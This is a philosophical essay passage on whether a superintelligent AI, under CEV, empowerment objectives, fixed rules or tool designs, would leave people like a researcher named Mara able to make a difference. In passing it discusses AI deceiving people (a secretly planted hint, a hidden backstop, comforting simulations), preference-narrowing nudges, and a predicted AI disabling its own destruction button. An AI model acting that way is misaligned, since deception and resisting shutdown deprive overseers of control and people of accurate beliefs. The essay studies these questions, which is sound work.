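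### Atkins's question

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift". He answered that CEV was the best way he could think of to give humanity time to grow up. He also said the gift wouldn't really be alien, because the programmers and donors were human and intended the AI to fix things. He called this "humanity solving its own problems, if on a highly abstract level".

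The second answer is a fair reply to someone who objects to help from aliens, but it doesn't help someone who wants things to depend on her, because humanity can solve a problem while nearly every human being does nothing about it. Suppose a hundred people build the AI and it cures every disease tomorrow. Those hundred have made an enormous difference, but Mara has made none, and for her it is as if the AI had arrived from another planet. The builders will also have little to do from then on.

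Yudkowsky concedes that before direct voting begins, it would be hard to trace moral responsibility for the AI's particular choices, because perhaps no individual intended them. In Arbital's version, the builders keep a little more power than other people. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project and uses them to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it.

His first answer is better because it makes the AI's help temporary. A woman whose brother pays off her debts may find it easier to run her own life afterwards. It would be very different if he also chose her career, did her job and brought up her children until she felt ready. Which kind of help CEV resembles depends on how much is left to do when the breathing space ends.

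### Why the wish is consistent

An AI can consistently be asked to give people things that they bring about themselves, as long as it judges whole histories and not just end states. Suppose some villagers want a footbridge and also want to be the ones who build it. In one history they finish it in June. In another the AI puts up an identical bridge on the same day, while they watch. If the AI judges only the end state, the two histories are equally good and the villagers' second wish makes no sense. If it judges the whole history, it can rank the bridge they built first, the bridge it built second and no bridge last. It can then satisfy their first choice by leaving the bridge to them.

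Most real choices also involve a loss of welfare. In the following example, the AI can do everything for people, set a few background rules for the world and leave the rest to them, or shut down. I have made up scores for people's welfare (W) and efficacy (E). The total is W + aE, where *a* is the weight that people would give to efficacy after extrapolation.

| Option | W | E | Total if a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
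|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Set background rules | 80 | 60 | 80 | 110 | 140 | 200 |
| Shut down | 30 | 90 | 30 | 75 | 120 | 210 |

People who don't care about efficacy would want the AI to do everything. Setting rules lowers welfare by 20 points and raises efficacy by 60, so it becomes the best choice when *a* is above 20/60, or 1/3. Moving from rules to shutdown lowers welfare by another 50 points and raises efficacy by only 30, so shutdown is best only when *a* is above 50/30, or 5/3, which means people would have to care considerably more about efficacy than about welfare.

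The thresholds depend on the invented scores, and real values may not add up so neatly. For example, having some important things depend on you may matter a great deal, but each additional one may matter less. Then the first 60 points of efficacy would be worth more per point than the next 30, and it would take even more to justify a shutdown.

The result changes if step 3 is right and the AI's presence is enough to remove efficacy. The background rules then score (80, 0), which is worse than full action at any weight. Shutdown is the only other alternative, and it beats full action when 30 + 90*a* is greater than 100, which requires *a* to be above 7/9. An AI that wrongly accepted step 3 would therefore do everything for people if they cared moderately about efficacy (*a* = 1/2) and shut down if they cared more (*a* = 1), although background rules would have been better in both cases.

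Even a shutdown might not satisfy a defender of step 3, since people would still know how to build another AI. If, as in the regress about unbuilt machines, being able to build one is enough to make people unneeded, then shutdown scores (30, 0) and the AI should do everything, however much people care about efficacy.

### Patients and people who want to be needed

So far everyone has had the same *a*. Suppose instead that some people give efficacy a weight of 2, everyone else gives it 0, and the AI averages everyone's totals. If more than a sixth of people care about efficacy, the average weight is above 1/3 and the AI sets background rules. It shuts down only if more than five sixths of people do.

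However, an average doesn't show who is harmed by the decision. If the AI shuts down, an average welfare score of 30 includes both people who are perfectly well and patients who die. Under CEV, the AI would look for agreement and wouldn't have to add up scores in this way. People's wishes about their own lives seldom conflict with other people's. Someone who prefers to bake her own bread can do so while her neighbour lets the AI bake his. Mara's wish is more difficult because it concerns her patients' lives, and they can't both depend on her for the cure and have it tomorrow.

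People with a fatal disease would presumably want an AI to cure it tomorrow, and so would most people who value efficacy if they fell ill. Curing fatal diseases is therefore among the things on which people's extrapolated wishes are most likely to cohere. People would probably disagree more about an AI that wrote all the operas or designed all the footbridges. Arbital explains how a minority might get its way in such matters. A small group that felt strongly about animals could protect them because hardly anybody else would gain much by hurting them. Similarly, people who care about efficacy could keep the AI out of opera if few others cared much who wrote it, but they couldn't keep it out of medicine, because other people's lives would be at stake.

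A minority's power also depends on what happens if people fail to agree. Arbital refers to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which groups use a limited amount of influence on whatever matters most to them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of the original model, in which each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if negotiations break down. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell would then cancel out the value of heaven, so this group could demand almost anything in exchange for not creating hell.

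People who want the AI switched off don't want to hurt anyone, but they may still gain or lose depending on the baseline. If the AI stays off until everyone agrees to turn it on, the patients have to make concessions to the people who want it off. If the AI cures people until everyone agrees that it should stop, the people who want to be needed have to make the concessions. The baseline affects who gets their way, just as it affected how much difference Mara made.

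Yudkowsky also advised, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, that if people might settle on several different views after reflection, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide itself. This is a reason to cure fatal diseases now. The AI can withdraw later if people decide they want more to depend on their own actions, but it can't bring back people who died while it waited. It is also a reason to hold back discoveries that nobody urgently needs, because the AI can reveal the answer to a mathematical problem later but can't make people forget it.

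### Whether the wish would survive

CEV only starts from what people want now, so extrapolation might remove the wish to make a difference. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a general reason to expect this, pointing out that knowledge can remove goals as well as help people achieve them, and that nobody watches a film they already know. If Mara knew everything the AI knew, she would not want to search for a cure, because she would already have it.

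One reader answered that the AI should ask the wiser Mara what she wants for the Mara who knows less, not what she wants for herself. You can recommend a film to a friend even if you don't want to see it again. This seems right, so losing interest in a question you have answered doesn't show that you would stop valuing the search.

The condition that we be more the people we wished we were is a greater threat to Mara's wish. She might say that the AI should stay off so that humanity can mature, when really she can't stand being overtaken. If she would be ashamed of that motive, the AI should discount it, as it discounts Fred's hatred of Steve. It may also have to discount her wish that the patients depend on her, since that amounts to wishing that they had nobody else to save them. But a composer who wants her village's new opera to depend on her isn't wishing harm on anyone, so becoming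 a better person gives her no obvious reason to stop wanting that.

The condition about growing up together is harder to apply, because people's attitudes depend on the world they grow up in. If the AI imagines them growing up while it does everything for them, they may stop caring about being needed, as Lederman expects future generations to do, but if it imagines them growing up without it, they may go on caring. Arbital describes a similar problem, which is that builders can't simply ask what civilisation will think in a thousand years, since the AI will have influenced the answer. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still trying to avoid a related circularity, in which CEV predicts what people would come to regret, but their regrets depend partly on what CEV does.

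Suppose people would lose the wish to be needed, however the AI imagined them growing up. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks might have asked a superintelligence for glorious deaths in battle, and they would have been horrified to find none in the future that CEV chose. Most people now don't think we have lost anything valuable now that so few of us die in battle. Our descendants might feel the same about losing the wish to be needed for a cure.

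They might also be wrong, since people who have never had something often don't know what they are missing. The AI can use distance to judge whether they are. If it could explain to Mara why she would stop caring, and she would come to agree after some thought, she is like Fred when he learns where the diamond is. If no explanation would make sense to her, Yudkowsky would require far stronger evidence and agreement before letting the AI act on the change. When the change passes this test, step 4 is false of CEV, because its builders meant it to serve what people would want on reflection, which would no longer include efficacy. Mara as she is today would still lose something she wants.

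### Häggström and the endless improvement

A deeper worry is that people's wishes about striving contradict each other. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström asks us to imagine everyone lying in bed with electrodes that constantly give them the most pleasant experiences possible. He thinks nearly everyone would reject this future because it contains nothing to strive for. So we want a future, F1, that gives us something to strive for, which means that F1 must lack something.

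F2 is F1 with the missing thing added. Häggström says F2 must be better, because otherwise the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. If F2 still contains something to strive for, there is a better future, F3, and so on. He fears that the sequence ends with the beds and electrodes, or something equally absurd. In that case, even a superintelligence could offer no acceptable future. He isn't sure the problem is that serious, and suspects there may be a way around it.

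A reader replied that the whole sequence of choosing a goal, struggling towards it, reaching it and looking back on how you have grown may be good for you, and not just its separate parts. This exposes the weak step in the argument. When the villagers want to build their own bridge, "the same, but with the bridge" can mean either that they finish it or that the AI delivers it. Finishing the bridge is better than never having it, because it was worth working for, but it doesn't follow that having it delivered is better than building it.

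The argument is stronger when people care mainly about the end state, as Mara's patients do about their health. For them it is better if the AI supplies what is missing. But even if that is true of many things, the sequence needn't lead to the electrodes, because efficacy can become one of the missing things. In the scored example with *a* = 1, the total rises from 120 to 140 when the AI goes from being shut down to setting background rules, then falls to 100 when it does everything. People could want every step up to the background rules and refuse the last one.

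Even if there were a better alternative to every possible future, some futures could still be acceptable. You could always wish for a pound more than you are offered, but that is no reason to refuse the money. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to find a future that is good enough, rather than the best possible one.

People's preferences may really be circular. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores fits those preferences, but you can still help him. You could offer him all three and see which he picks, or let him choose the topping while you make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If our wishes about striving were circular, an AI could likewise cure fatal diseases and leave the rest to us. But Häggström's reader also warned that a richer theory of what is good for people is harder to get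 an AI to apply without some perverse result.

### Criticism from 2026

Suppose the AI secretly leaves a hint in Mara's notes, and she finds the cure in year 2 without suspecting she had help. This saves 8,000 of the people who would have died before year 10, and she is delighted with her discovery. The hint is the medical equivalent of moving Fred's diamond. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on whether AI should follow people's aspirations or their flaws, CEV would allow it if idealised humanity approved of such deception, because CEV is "volitional all the way down".

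The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which the AI must respect even if people would want otherwise. It argues that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. Above the floor, the AI defers to people's differing values. The floor would keep Mara from believing she had done more than she had. It wouldn't protect her efficacy, because an AI could truthfully announce a cure for everything tomorrow and still meet all these requirements. The same argument doesn't easily extend to efficacy, since people can achieve most of their goals without any particular person being needed. CEV risks deceiving people, but it would at least give efficacy whatever weight they would want it to have.

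*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) had already rejected the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, holding instead that each of us has the "thick and particularistic morality" of our own culture. If so, people in one culture might need to feel useful while people in another did not, and more knowledge might not remove the difference. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent and that the AI must not force an answer. But where people disagree about whether their own actions need to matter, an AI that does nothing still gives one side what it wants.

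*Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It considers many actors with different goals, rather than what a single superintelligence should aim for, and emphasises people's flourishing throughout the process of creating and using AI. This sounds closer to what Mara wants, because she cares how the cure comes about. CEV can take that into account too, since people can want a particular history as well as a particular end state. The difference is that under CEV, the AI works out what people would choose and begins to act on it before they have chosen.

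Yudkowsky thought people should still invent their own philosophies, and that the AI would probably hurt them by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He wanted it to help silently. Mara could then spend ten years thinking about how much people ought to do for themselves and reach her own conclusion. But unless people had begun to vote directly by then, the AI would have acted on its own answer ten years earlier, and her conclusion would change nothing.

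## Designs meant to leave human action its effect

If a CEV system found that people want to make a difference, it would still need a way to help them while leaving them able to do so. There are at least five candidates, ranging from changing the rules the world runs on to changing people themselves.

### Fixed background rules

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways powerful help can go wrong. It can break the link between a person's choices and the outcome she wants, and her trust in it can take away her reason to try. Some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds have the second problem, because nothing they could do matters enough to them, even though they could still do plenty. Human helpers rarely cause the first problem, because they can't foresee or control enough of anyone else's life.

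Suppose a powerful AI wants a person to make at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she made 99.975% of the money herself. On another, her work made no difference, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole million. If she holds the second view, she would rather have an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 and lets her earn $999,750 on top. That gift is 4,000 times as large, but it interferes less, because if she earns *e* dollars, she ends up with $1,000,000 + *e*. With the first AI, she ends up with $1,000,000 however little she earns.

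A reader suggested putting this more simply by asking what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. We asked the same question about Mara's backstop. An AI that predicts gaps and fills them in advance takes away as much of your work's effect as one that fills them afterwards.

Yudkowsky's proposal applies the idea of the flat gift to the whole world. He compares it to the legal practice of following precedent, which gives people a predictable environment in which to plan their own futures. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so instead of praying for it to spare their aeroplanes, they learn how it works and build accordingly. An AI could likewise give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to learn, and otherwise leave them alone. He offers this as a minimum standard for other designs.

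Suppose the AI changes human biology so that Mara's disease kills 500 people a year instead of 1,000. This halves the number of people who die while she works, from 10,000 to 5,000, and the number her five-year lead saves, from 5,000 to 2,500. But the change doesn't respond to what she does, so if she resigns, 2,500 more people will die. She still causes the cure, achieves something difficult and decides for herself what to work on. She isn't needed in the strict sense, because the AI could have abolished the disease altogether. If unused capability counts, then, fixed rules don't make her needed.

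Yudkowsky probably wouldn't leave Mara even the other half. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it. He wants fixed rules for the parts of life where the process matters as well as the result.

The most useful rules need a mind to apply them. Gravity depends on mass, but a rule that no child ever drowns would need something that can recognise a child, tell drowning from diving and step in each time. One reader feared that people would be living in a world run by an alien mind. Someone replied in the comments that judges also reason in complicated ways, and that we can predict them because we think as they do, but conceded that a mind much cleverer than ours would be harder to predict. So the AI would have to choose between crude rules that people could learn and subtle ones that would help them more.

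### Keeping superior minds away

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky proposes keeping superintelligences out of human affairs while people become more intelligent at a pace that is good for them. They would eventually decide what kind of galaxy to create, and might then create new people who were Minds from the start. He asks readers what they would prefer if they *already* had long life, health and the promise of growth, so the AI would presumably cure Mara's disease before it withdrew.

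After that, people would cause things, make a difference, achieve difficult things and decide for themselves much as they do now. Unlike the other designs, this one also lets people catch up with the AI. Mara might one day be able to do everything it could have done for her, whereas the Culture's citizens ask a Mind for whatever they want and never seem to get any cleverer.

However, Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with other minds. He thinks the first superintelligence should have no conscious experience if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone. An unconscious machine wouldn't replace people as the main characters, but it could leave them as little to do as a conscious one could, so the design keeps their actions meaningful only if the machine also limits what it does.

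The reader Zubon, who worried about a person raised to the computer's level, also saw that limiting everyone to a healthy pace wouldn't solve the problem, because that pace varies from person to person. Suppose Mara and a colleague start out working at the same speed, but hers doubles every ten years and his every five. After 50 years he is 32 times as fast as she is, so he does in 11 days what takes her a year. The AI could hold him back, but Zubon thought it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for it. Whatever held him back would also have to be more powerful than he was and stay nearby.

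Another reader observes that in the Culture novels, people who want to become much more than human leave for another form of existence before they can influence anyone who stays. A third reader calls this a literary dodge, and the fastest-growing people have no obvious reason to leave. A better defence is that the colleague is human too. If he cures the next disease, its patients will have depended on a person, though not on Mara. Uneven growth would concentrate efficacy in a few people without destroying it, which is bad for nearly everyone else but less bad than an AI that did everything.

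If superior minds can make human actions matter less even without using their abilities, sending those minds away helps only if distance matters. Aslan's absence from Narnia gave us reason to doubt that it does.

### Making human power the AI's goal

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value. More knowledge, health, wealth and influence will help people get whatever they want in the long run, so the AI can aim to increase their *empowerment* and let them decide what to do with it.

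Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what happens later. In the version that uses later states of the world,

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that knowing the action tells us about the state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose her actions. If a woman stands in a room with eight doors that lead to eight different places, her empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If a guard takes her to the same place whichever door she picks, it is zero.

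This measures the difference an agent *could* make, by any means. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats it as a measure of difference-making, counting only the actions that the agent has the resources to take. For the AI that acts on request, consider only whether Mara asks it for the cure in year 10. If nobody else would ask, the outcome depends on her and she has 1 bit of empowerment. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else will ask, she has only about 0.11 bits. So the measure reflects that she matters less when others would do the same, but it counts asking for the cure as much as ten years of research.

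Cannell accepts this consequence. He expects that it would be easier for the AI to do the hard work itself, at least until people had transferred their minds to computers, and that it could make people rich more effectively than teach them to make money. An AI with this aim would leave Mara with more power than anyone has ever had, but it would probably cure her patients first, since they would have no power if they died.

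Cannell draws on an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques, who trained a software assistant to maximise the choices open to another agent in a simple grid world. The assistant opened doors for the other agent without knowing its goal, and moved out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to the reward, because the other agent would have had fewer options inside.

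Several of Cannell's readers thought this failure was typical. People have to give up options to achieve anything. A tourist in a deep-sea submarine and a protester tied to a tree have both chosen to be able to do less for a while. An AI that maximised your empowerment would have you save money and never spend it. One reader cited a study in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft that has landed has fewer places to go.

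Cannell replied that the game was too short, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead of her has more options if she lands. He also suggested using people's actual values for short-term choices and empowerment for long-term ones, which is why his title says "almost". The reader answered that it is hard to say where the long term begins, and an AI that looks too few years ahead will hover instead of landing, while one that looks too many years ahead will hoard.

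### Whether serving people's intentions is enough

An AI that simply does what people intend would let the tourist board her submarine, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it would gradually leave people with fewer options. Such an AI earns approval by satisfying people's intentions, which is easier if those intentions become simpler.

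They illustrate the argument with a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good on average. Random influences change how much she values each option, but she goes on choosing all four. Then they add an AI that knows her values, recommends the option she seems to value most and slightly raises its value to her. Each nudge is 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet she ends up choosing one option almost every time.

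The random influences push in every direction and tend to cancel out, while the AI keeps pushing towards whatever is already ahead. So the simulation shows how little steady pressure it takes to narrow someone's choices if recommending an option makes her value it more. It isn't evidence that real systems have this effect. The person still causes her outcomes and still has all four options, so what she has lost is closer to deciding for herself.

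Mitelut and his co-authors define agency as having many good options in the future, and they want the AI to score its effect on agency separately from people's approval. The AI would receive an extra penalty for making any goal less attainable, so that it couldn't easily justify removing one option by improving another. They concede that it may be impossible to calculate the effect on agency for everyone an action affects. They suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would protect Mara's freedom to do research but not the difference her research makes.

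### Attempts to build and repair the objective

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a writing assistant based on a language model. Under certain assumptions, its method trains the assistant to suggest text that would give a person little empowerment if she wrote it herself. If another language model can predict what she will write next, writing it herself gives her little control over what follows. The assistant might therefore complete the standard ending of a letter but leave her to write the sentence that accepts or refuses a job.

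This division of work makes sense while the AI predicts people badly. But the more predictable Mara is, the more of her work the assistant takes over. If an AI could foresee every experiment she would run, none of them would count as a real choice, and the AI could run them all. Her research would still be difficult for her and still save lives, so predictability is a poor guide to what she would mind losing.

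Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with people's ability to reach goals. For each goal that a person might have, the AI estimates the probability *C* that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of four goals she picks has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with eight goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever she picks has log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit.

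The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest. At one setting, it wouldn't take away one person's last bit of power even if doing so would give unlimited power to three others who had one bit each. Heitzig and Potham predict from small mathematical models that the AI would keep its menus of options short, commit itself in advance so that people could plan, and ask for confirmation of important orders. It would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect that it might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people.

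*C* includes whatever the AI does to help, so if the disease disappears when Mara gives the order, she counts as fully able to cure it. Heitzig and Potham say that reducing people's dependence on the AI would require an extra adjustment, such as making it plan as though it might at any time start acting at random or even trying to reduce human power. An AI that planned this way would have a reason to keep human researchers in practice. Mara's skill would then matter as a backup, although her patients would usually recover without it.

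*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising channel capacity can leave people with no influence over anything they care about. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and an AI that maximises channel capacity gives her a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals. She can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the AI instead let her reach any one of the four goals on any of the three turns, there would be only 13 histories (including the one where she reaches none), or about 3.7 bits.

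The researchers also consider how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. This measure ignores useless switches, but it can be high even when people don't get what they want. If someone rewired a machine so that the tea button made coffee and the coffee button made tea, an observer who knew this could still work out what each customer wanted, though nobody would get it. The researchers don't claim that either measure, or the ability to reach goals, is a safe objective by itself.

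One of their results comes closer to what Mara wants. It compares how often people reach the goals they pursue with how often they would reach them by chance. Suppose a woman has ten possible goals that don't conflict. If she always reaches the one she pursues and none of the others, the result guarantees a score of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If an AI grants all ten whatever she does, she still gets everything she pursues, but the guaranteed score falls to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this for monitoring AI systems in use, not as a training goal.

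They also allow goals to concern whole histories, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Mara's "My patients recover because of my research" could be such a goal, so an AI that kept many goals within reach would have some reason to leave that one to her. But it would give the goal no more weight than eating the apple, and as long as Mara had plenty of other goals, it would lose little by dropping this one.

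An empowering AI responds to what people do, so it has to be available all the time. If an AI's capability makes human action matter less even when unused, this is one of the worst designs, because people would always have access to something that could do the job better.

### Tools that people direct

Builders could also decide not to make an AI that pursues goals by itself. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that governments and businesses prioritize "tool-like autonomy-enhancing systems" over AI agents. They argue that an economy designed for endless growth will produce AI with the same aim, so they would treat AI as a commons and change the economy too. They share some of Mara's worry, and quote John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning that the end of scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose".

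A tool does what someone tells it to and then stops. Mara would choose the disease, the question and the next experiment, and the tool would do the calculations. She would still make her own decisions and cause the cure. But the better the tool, the less difference she would make, because her rivals would have it too. If it made everyone's research five times as fast, she would find the cure in year 2 and the others would find it in year 3, so 1,000 lives would depend on her instead of 5,000. If it made research a hundred times as fast, patients would get the cure much sooner, but only 50 lives would depend on her.

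These numbers also show that there is no sharp line between a tool and an AI that can do everything. A program that designs a cure whenever someone types "cure this disease" waits for instructions and stops when it has finished, but it leaves Mara nothing difficult to do. To protect achievement and difference-making, the builders would have to limit what the tool can do, not just forbid it to start tasks on its own, and patients would then die whom a better tool would have saved.

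People may also stop directing their tools. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people will lose control even to an AI that serves their interests and never forces them, because they will let it decide once it makes better decisions than they do. Institutions will then distrust human judgement, and people will lose the skills they would need to take back control. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't look after their own interests. People would have to choose between submitting to the AI and running their own lives less well.

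Krook's claim that it would become illogical for people to decide for themselves is true only of those who care about nothing except results. The people in the betting experiment who gave up part of their earnings to rely on their own answers weren't being illogical if they valued doing so. His argument is much stronger when a worse decision would harm someone else. A doctor who overrules a better diagnosis because she values her autonomy is risking her patient's health, and the hospital should stop her. This is a problem for Mara, because medicine is where people would have the best reasons to let the tool decide.

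If an AI's unused capability can make human actions matter less, restricting AI to tools helps more than any design that relies on an all-capable AI, as long as nobody builds an all-capable one. Even then, people might know how to build it, which brings back the regress about machines that exist only as plans.

### Changing the wish or hiding the AI

All the designs so far restrict the AI or redirect it. An alternative is to let it do everything and change people so that they don't mind. Yudkowsky mentions a version of this in *Amputation of Destiny*, where he says new people could have emotions that wouldn't make them feel overshadowed by greater minds. He is more cautious about changing people who already exist, and in *Free to Optimize* he says he tries to think of ways to change the environment before changing anybody.

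If new people never have the wish, nobody needs to lose anything. Mara, though, already wants her patients to depend on her. Suppose the AI offered her a pill that would stop her wanting this. It would end her disappointment without giving her any false beliefs. She might still refuse it, as a father who has to work abroad might refuse a pill that would stop him missing his daughter. He wants to see her, and the pill would only stop him wanting to. But people often give up wishes they can no longer satisfy, and we don't usually pity a retired surgeon who has stopped wanting to operate. Much depends on whether Mara chooses the change and would approve of it beforehand.

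Hiding the AI would change what she believed without changing her wish. Yudkowsky considers an AI that pretends it won't help people and then helps them in an emergency. He says this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, though a superintelligence might be a better liar. He rejects the idea anyway, saying, "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do."

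People might be easy to deceive about whether their actions have an effect. Mitelut and colleagues review psychological research in which people felt they had caused things they hadn't, and they worry that an AI could learn to preserve the feeling of control while taking control away. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny*, by contrast, proposes simulations, run by superintelligences, in which people believe they are saving the world with their best friends. The friends would be real digital minds with invented memories, and the AI would design them to be glad of the deception when they found out.

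This is very like the experience machine, except that the friendships would be real. The heroes would be wrong to think their actions mattered, because nobody would need saving. Hiding a backstop from Mara would be a smaller deception, since her patients would be real and she would cure them. But she would wrongly believe that they would die without her.

The comparison fails if the AI is unused, like the one in the sealed vault, because Mara would be right that 5,000 people depended on her. Keeping the AI secret could even save lives, since she wouldn't lose heart. The patients, rather than Mara, would have a grievance, because they might have demanded that someone switch the AI on if they had known about it.

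### The five designs compared

| Design | What it protects | Does it help if unused capability counts? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed background rules | Causing, making a difference, achieving and deciding, wherever the rules leave something to do | No. The AI could have made rules that did more. | The most useful rules need a mind to apply them. |
| Superior minds kept away | Causing, making a difference, achieving and deciding, once the emergencies are over | Only if distance matters | The people who grow fastest overtake everyone else. |
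| Human power as the AI's goal | Deciding, and making a difference by giving orders | No. The AI is always available. | It counts the AI's work as the person's own power. |
| Tools that people direct | Causing and deciding, and also achieving and making a difference if the tools are weak | Yes, if nobody builds an all-capable AI and unbuilt machines don't count | Better tools save more lives but leave people less to do. |
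| Changed wishes or beliefs | None of the five, though people no longer feel the loss | A changed wish removes the complaint. A hidden AI removes only the feeling. | People want to matter, not just to feel that they do. |

Some of these designs conflict. Under fixed rules, people can still make a difference because the AI doesn't respond to individuals, whereas an empowering AI has to respond to them all the time. If it gave Mara extra help whenever her research went badly, it would increase her power but reduce the difference her work made. Fixed rules are more compatible with limited tools. The AI could abolish fatal diseases and then stop, leaving people with weak tools and plenty of unfinished work, but Mara would have to find something other than medicine to do.
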